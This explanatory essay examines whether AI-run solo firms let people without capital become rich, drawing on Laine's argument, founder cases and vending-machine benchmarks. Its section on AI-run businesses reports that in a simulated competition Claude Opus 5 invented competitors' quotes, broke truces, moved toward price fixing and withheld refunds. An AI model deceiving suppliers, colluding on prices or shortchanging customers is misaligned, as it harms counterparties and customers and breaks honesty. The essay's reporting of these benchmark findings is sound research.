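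The most striking case for the objection is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. Matthew Gallagher started it at home in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, and he has hired only his brother. PYMNTS's *The Weekender* puts its reported first-year sales at $401 million, from 250,000 customers, with a net profit margin of 16.2%. That would be a profit of about $65 million, more than 3,000 times what he started with.

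PYMNTS also reports that Medvi is on course for $1.8 billion in revenue in 2026. Reports that call Medvi a billion-dollar company rely on this sales forecast, which doesn't establish what a buyer would pay for the firm. Even if Medvi were valued above $1 billion, it would not meet the definition of a one-person company, because two brothers work there. AI has replaced much of the office work, but most of the medical work still needs people. Two people can't examine 250,000 patients or fill their prescriptions, so Medvi relies on other firms' doctors and pharmacies.

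Medvi's market also carries legal risks. Many online clinics sell compounded versions of weight-loss drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. In Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies*, Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the firms that received letters about false or misleading claims for such drugs. In its letter to another company on the list, *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), the FDA objected to claims on the company's website about its compounded products. A warning letter is an accusation and doesn't establish that a firm broke the law. But if misleading claims helped sell the drugs, some of the sales that people credit to AI were due to those claims.

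Polsia comes closer to the definition. It sells an AI service that is meant to build and run a whole company for its customers, and its founder, Ben Broca, who also goes by Ben Cera, has no employees. Garfinkle reported that he announced on LinkedIn in March 2026 that revenue was running at $4.5 million a year. By July the company had 10,000 paying customers and expected $10 million in revenue for the year. It also raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million, as Chowdhry reported in *Polsia*. The newsletter Cutting through the Noise found no higher valuation for a truly solo company, though Polsia's would still have to quadruple to make it a unicorn.

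Broca told Garfinkle that he has an outsourced "virtual team", in which a law firm acts as his general counsel and another company looks after his computing infrastructure. Garfinkle was sceptical about revenue claims by AI startups in general, and Broca replied that his users were active enough to make his revenue fairly stable.

His costs show that a firm can be expensive to run even without wages. Polsia paid Anthropic based on how much its customers used Claude, and lost money on many of them. Broca has since switched to free Chinese models. Nolan reports that AI bills at small startups can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, comparable to the salaries they replace. A founder with investors can run at a loss until costs fall, but one living on savings may have to stop.

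Polsia has so far made its founder rich, but its prices suggest that its customers' businesses take in little on average. Polsia charges $49 a month plus 20% of whatever the customer's business earns, according to the newsletter Savvymonk. If all 10,000 customers paid the monthly fee for a year, that would bring in about $5.9 million. Even if the remaining $4.1 million of the expected revenue came entirely from Polsia's 20% share, the customers' businesses would be taking in only about $2,000 a year each on average.

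### Starting wealth, profit and survival

Neither Stripe's figures nor the Census applications show how much money founders had before they started. The well-known cases suggest that many were already doing well. Before starting Polsia, Broca studied engineering at Columbia University and co-founded a home-design startup that raised about $17 million. He then spent several years as an early employee of CloudKitchens, run by Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick. He built Polsia with $1 million of early investment and never spent most of it, according to GTMnow's *Inside the Company that Raised $30M at a $250M Valuation*. The record that persuaded investors to fund him may have mattered more than the money.

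Maor Shlomo built Base44, a tool for making software by describing it to a chatbot, in four months and sold it for $80 million in June 2025. He had already spent seven years building an investor-funded company of more than 100 people. Claire Vo was a technology executive when she used ChatGPT to help write an app for managing new products. Her company now has 100,000 users and expects a profit of at least $1 million this year, but she told the *Journal* that her industry contacts and reputation were crucial, and that people underrate the work it took. Gallagher's $20,000 and Snyder's lack of training are better evidence for the objection than either of these cases, though $20,000 is still more than many households could risk.

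Outside investment hasn't become easy to get either. A San Francisco accelerator that gives solo founders money and guidance in return for shares recently had 4,500 applicants for ten places, almost five times as many as when it opened. More people are seeking investment because AI has made it cheaper to reach the stage where they can ask for it.

Revenue is also a poor guide to what founders can keep. Troy Johnston, who used AI to write an app that helps people get the most from their credit cards, makes a profit of about $3,000 a month. That is $36,000 a year and still growing, which could usefully supplement a salary but won't move him far up the wealth distribution. Polsia's revenue is hundreds of times his profit, but it has lost money on many of its customers.

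Failed firms are even harder to see, because a business's application stays in the count after the business closes. Samir Ahmad left Verizon after almost 20 years to start a coaching and consulting firm, using AI as what he called his chief of staff. The business faded within months, and he now works full-time for a utility company. Carey's study of what successful solo founders have in common leaves out people like him, since it includes only startups with at least two years of revenue. The startups in the study also date from 2022 and 2023, before the AI agents that now run much of a small company's daily work.

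To find out whether AI is helping people move up, economists would need to track founders, including those who fail, from before they start a firm until well after. Norway's tax registers make this possible, but the study of its richest households ends in 2019. Without such records, economists can't rule out that the boom in solo firms consists largely of well-paid professionals who have left their employers, in which case it would do little to change who is rich.

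## Whether human founders keep an edge once AI can found firms

People without much money have sometimes beaten far richer rivals in business. Laine's explanation is that talent is hard to buy. An investor can order most equipment, but exceptional people are harder to hire because it often takes talent in a field to recognise it in others. Employers who can't recognise it compete for the few people with proven records. Many of the best people also care more about a discipline or a mission than about pay, and Laine thinks top entrepreneurs would probably make poor employees. A venture capital fund that pays a high price for part of a small startup is betting that a handful of people can outperform rivals with far more money.

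Laine's main example comes from the space industry. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he started the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000. SpaceX started two years later and, according to Laine, had much less funding for most of its history, yet it left Blue Origin far behind. He also cites the Wright brothers, who had only the resources of a bicycle shop and still beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane.

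A reader on the forum LessWrong disputes the SpaceX example, arguing that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin. The reader adds that SpaceX's money came with more obligations, because it came from investors and customers rather than a single owner. When Drago and Laine revised the argument in 2025, they left out both historical examples and kept the one about investors and founders. A few famous cases couldn't show how often talent beats money anyway, because people remember the upstarts that won.

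### How a fund could do without founders

Labour-replacing AI would make talent easy to buy, because buyers could copy an exceptional AI worker. The copies would cost less than equivalent people and work on whatever the buyer chose. Laine concedes that buyers may find it hard to judge which AI is best, but they would no longer have to search for a different person for every job. A venture capital fund could therefore pay for hundreds of startups run entirely by AI, without finding a human founder or giving one a share of the profits.

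An invented example shows how this would affect someone with little money. Suppose starting an AI-run firm costs $20,000 and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A person with $20,000 can try once and has a 0.1% chance of success. A fund with $200 million can try 10,000 times and should expect about ten successes, with a chance of roughly one in 22,000 that every attempt fails.

The fund does no better per dollar than the individual. If 10,000 people each tried once, they would also have about ten successes, and those ten people would rise through luck, so Laine's claim that outlier success becomes impossible is too strong for this case. But the other 9,990 people would lose their savings, while the fund would earn the average return with little risk.

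Today, a gifted founder is an exception to this arithmetic. If one in 20 of the founder's attempts succeeds, each is as valuable to the fund as 50 ordinary attempts, which would cost it $1 million. The fund therefore has good reason to back the founder and leave them a large share of the firm. If AI later gives everyone the same judgement, a person with $20,000 will also have a 5% chance of success, but the fund can expect 500 successes and will no longer need the founder.

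Those odds would not last, because easy entry attracts competitors. Suppose each attempt costs $20,000 and customers can support only 100 new successes a year, each worth $100 million. With 100,000 attempts a year, one in 1,000 would succeed and the average attempt would be worth $100,000. Funds would keep adding attempts until there were 500,000, when one in 5,000 would succeed and the average attempt would be worth only the $20,000 it cost. Better AI would not improve an individual's odds if it improved every rival's attempt equally.

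Richer investors might also buy better AI. Drago and Laine acknowledge this and think its importance depends on how much extra intelligence is worth. It can be worth a great deal in races where the winner takes most of the reward, such as quantitative finance. It matters less where success depends on having a particular piece of information or waiting for a physical process. They know of no general argument for which condition matters more.

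### Imitation

Some founders already worry that AI makes their products easy to copy. 凤凰网科技 reports that Troy Johnston, who made the credit-card app, compared the situation to one in which everyone can draw King Arthur's sword. The same report quotes Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, who calls AI a natural business partner for people who lack connections or experience, but Johnston's competitors can use AI in the same way.

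A founder can still keep customers whom an imitator has to win. Carey found that nearly 30% of customers at the top tenth of solo startups came back the following month, compared with 8% at middling ones. After two years, the median solo founder who sold to businesses had more than four times the revenue of the median one who sold to consumers, as Johnston does. These comparisons suggest that writing the product is only part of what a successful founder does, though they don't show that loyal customers protect a firm from imitation. Laine's later period begins when AI can also do the founder's other work, including finding customers and learning what they need.

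### Would upstarts still win?

Another LessWrong reader asked why rich companies would start reliably beating upstarts when they don't now. The reader's example was Google, which invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google also had its own chips and data centres, vast amounts of data and hundreds of millions of users, but at the time it was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in AI.

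Google has since caught up, and by late 2026 its models were among the strongest available, alongside those of its two younger rivals. One of them, Anthropic, is now listed on the Nasdaq, as Fortune reported in November 2026. The example still shows that a rich incumbent can fail to keep newcomers out. It is weaker evidence about people without capital, since both newcomers needed enormous investment to compete.

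Laine can answer that new firms win through scarce human talent, and AI would make such talent plentiful. But large companies can also lose because they decide slowly or protect their existing products, and cheap AI workers would not necessarily fix either problem. New firms might therefore keep beating old ones. Even so, a fund could own the new firms, so companies could rise and fall without anyone new becoming rich.

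### New bottlenecks

Another objection, from a LessWrong reader, is that "capital" is too broad a category to predict who will be rich. Once AI makes labour cheap, value should move to whatever still limits production, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earth minerals. Owning a rare earth refinery would then matter far more than owning an ice cream truck. Companies that sell to ordinary consumers would also have reason to oppose companies that could prosper without those consumers.

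Laine replied that chip factories and power plants are capital. This is correct under his definition, but it doesn't address the point that some owners of capital could overtake others. Such shifts mostly help people who already own something, though. They would help the poor only if the new bottleneck were something poor people have, such as knowledge of a local market or legal control over useful data.

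The same reader argued that AI will at first reduce inequality, because the most expensive labour is the most profitable to replace. In a lawsuit, for example, a rich opponent can exhaust a poorer one with paperwork, but a poorer one who uses AI well may now be able to keep up. Laine agreed that this is a large benefit. Many people are now gaining access to skills that only the rich could afford, though those skills could still stop earning anyone a living later.

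### Customers who want a human

Human work would keep some market value if customers wanted a person to do it. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It could include doctors as well as performers, since patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and support them even if AI did all of the doctor's paperwork and analysis.

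Imas and colleagues tested this preference by asking people to bid real money for an art print. When only one print existed, people bid much more if a human had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell sharply, but bids for the AI print did not change. Imas thinks buyers value a connection with the artist, which feels weaker when hundreds of others own the same print.

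If the result holds more widely, human founders could lose some of their edge as their firms grow. A potter could earn a living from customers who like buying from a person, but the extra they pay might shrink as the business expanded. Star athletes and musicians are exceptions, because millions of people can follow the same person. Another reader of Laine's essay expected local entrepreneurs to thrive because people would rather use a taxi app made by a neighbour than one made by a distant investor. But a fund could hire human staff wherever customers wanted them and still own the business.

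Trammell, whose work with Patel predicts growing inequality, expects the human share of spending to become very small. He imagines someone in medieval Mongolia predicting that machines would soon supply all the horses, yoghurt and tents people could want, and that people would then spend their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell says either outcome is possible, and Imas stresses that economists lack the data on consumer preferences needed to settle the question.

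### AI that runs a business by itself

Founders would also keep an edge if AI remained a tool that needed human direction, which Laine at first expected only in a narrow range of futures. He and Drago later observed that a chief executive can matter even if someone else in the company is better at each of the executive's tasks. They suggested that taste, local knowledge and long-term planning might keep people in that role after AI surpassed them at most other work.

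Researchers have tested how well AI does without such direction, often by putting it in charge of vending machines. In an early test, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model ran one simulated machine. Each task was simple, but the models often did worse over long periods.

Early trials with real customers also went badly. In Project Vend, Anthropic worked with the testing company Andon Labs to put its Claude models in charge of small shops. Futurism describes a trial in a newspaper's offices, where one AI agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive, starting with $1,000. The kiosk's purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business ran out of money.

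Andon Labs' second simulation covers a year of business and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* defines the score as the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, and models at the time fell well short.

In a competitive version, several models run rival vending machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other models. It identified price fixing as a possible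 violation of American competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes. Across six runs, it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so treating customers badly was not necessary for success.

Andon Labs' earlier *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a less reassuring result, in which a Claude model behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. The owners of a real firm could be sued over this sort of misconduct, which gives them a reason to keep a person in charge. But that person could be an employee of the fund rather than a founder with a large share of the profits.

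The newest test is more demanding. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had each AI model manage 20 vending machines in places such as factories, campuses and offices for 180 simulated days. The model chose from 1,372 products, set prices, ordered stock for a shared warehouse and paid for every visit to refill a machine. The researchers based customer demand on sales records from 99 real machines. They compared the models with a conventional program that follows fixed rules for managing stock and tries out small price changes.

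Every manager started with 40,000 yuan. The table shows each AI model's final assets averaged over three runs, and the program's final assets from one run.

| Manager | Final assets (yuan) | Gain per dollar of AI fees (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | Not applicable |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 31,010 |
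| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 1,920 |

All 15 AI runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in every one of its runs. The others made mistakes that an attentive shopkeeper would probably avoid. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not been selling, although 2,158 were already in the warehouse. DeepSeek's model paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. GLM-5.3-Flash corrected an impossible restocking plan, then made the same mistake five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning.

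Shi and colleagues used a single simulated world and did not check whether real customers respond to prices as the simulated ones do. They also left out some of the strongest models available, so the results probably understate what AI could do at the time. None of these tests required AI to found a firm, because the researchers had already chosen the business and supplied the money. Polsia's customers ask AI to do more of the founder's job, and their businesses seem to have very little revenue on average.

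The costs in AutoVend support Laine's argument more than the rankings do. The figures imply that GPT-6.1 Sol's fees were about $240 per run, compared with starting cash worth more than $5,000. Someone with modest savings could afford an AI manager at that price, which helps newcomers now. But if good management becomes this cheap for everyone, the main difference between competitors will be how many machines and how much stock they can buy.

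### Spreading AI widely

Drago and Laine propose keeping people economically useful by spreading AI widely. In the short term, they want developers to build tools that make human workers more productive instead of agents that replace them. They also want cheap, open models that small businesses can adapt to their own knowledge, and ways for people to control data that AI firms would otherwise collect. They worry about a period when AI that can do a skilled job costs around $20,000 a year, which a company can easily pay to replace an employee but many individuals cannot afford.

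Drago and Laine admit that such tools would not keep people competitive forever. The tools might also widen income gaps in the meantime, since the most talented users could gain most. They still think a delay would be valuable, because more people could acquire a stake in the AI economy and voters would have time to respond.

For the longer term, they propose AI agents that each work for one person and follow that person's values and judgement in detail. The agent's work would earn its owner an income, which the state would tax. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, so that humans remained in charge of every firm.

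To answer Laine's argument about mobility, this plan would have to give people without capital something that a fund could not buy or copy. Access to AI would not be enough, because the fund could run far more of it. The ban would keep humans in charge, but those humans could be the fund's owners. A personal agent would help a poor person overtake a rich one only if that person's judgement or local knowledge made the agent more profitable than the fund's agents.

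But if human judgement were still worth that much, AI would not yet have replaced human labour in Laine's sense. The plan could therefore preserve mobility by delaying or preventing that replacement. If the replacement happened anyway, the plan's success would depend on how many people had already acquired capital, and people born later without capital would still need another way to rise.
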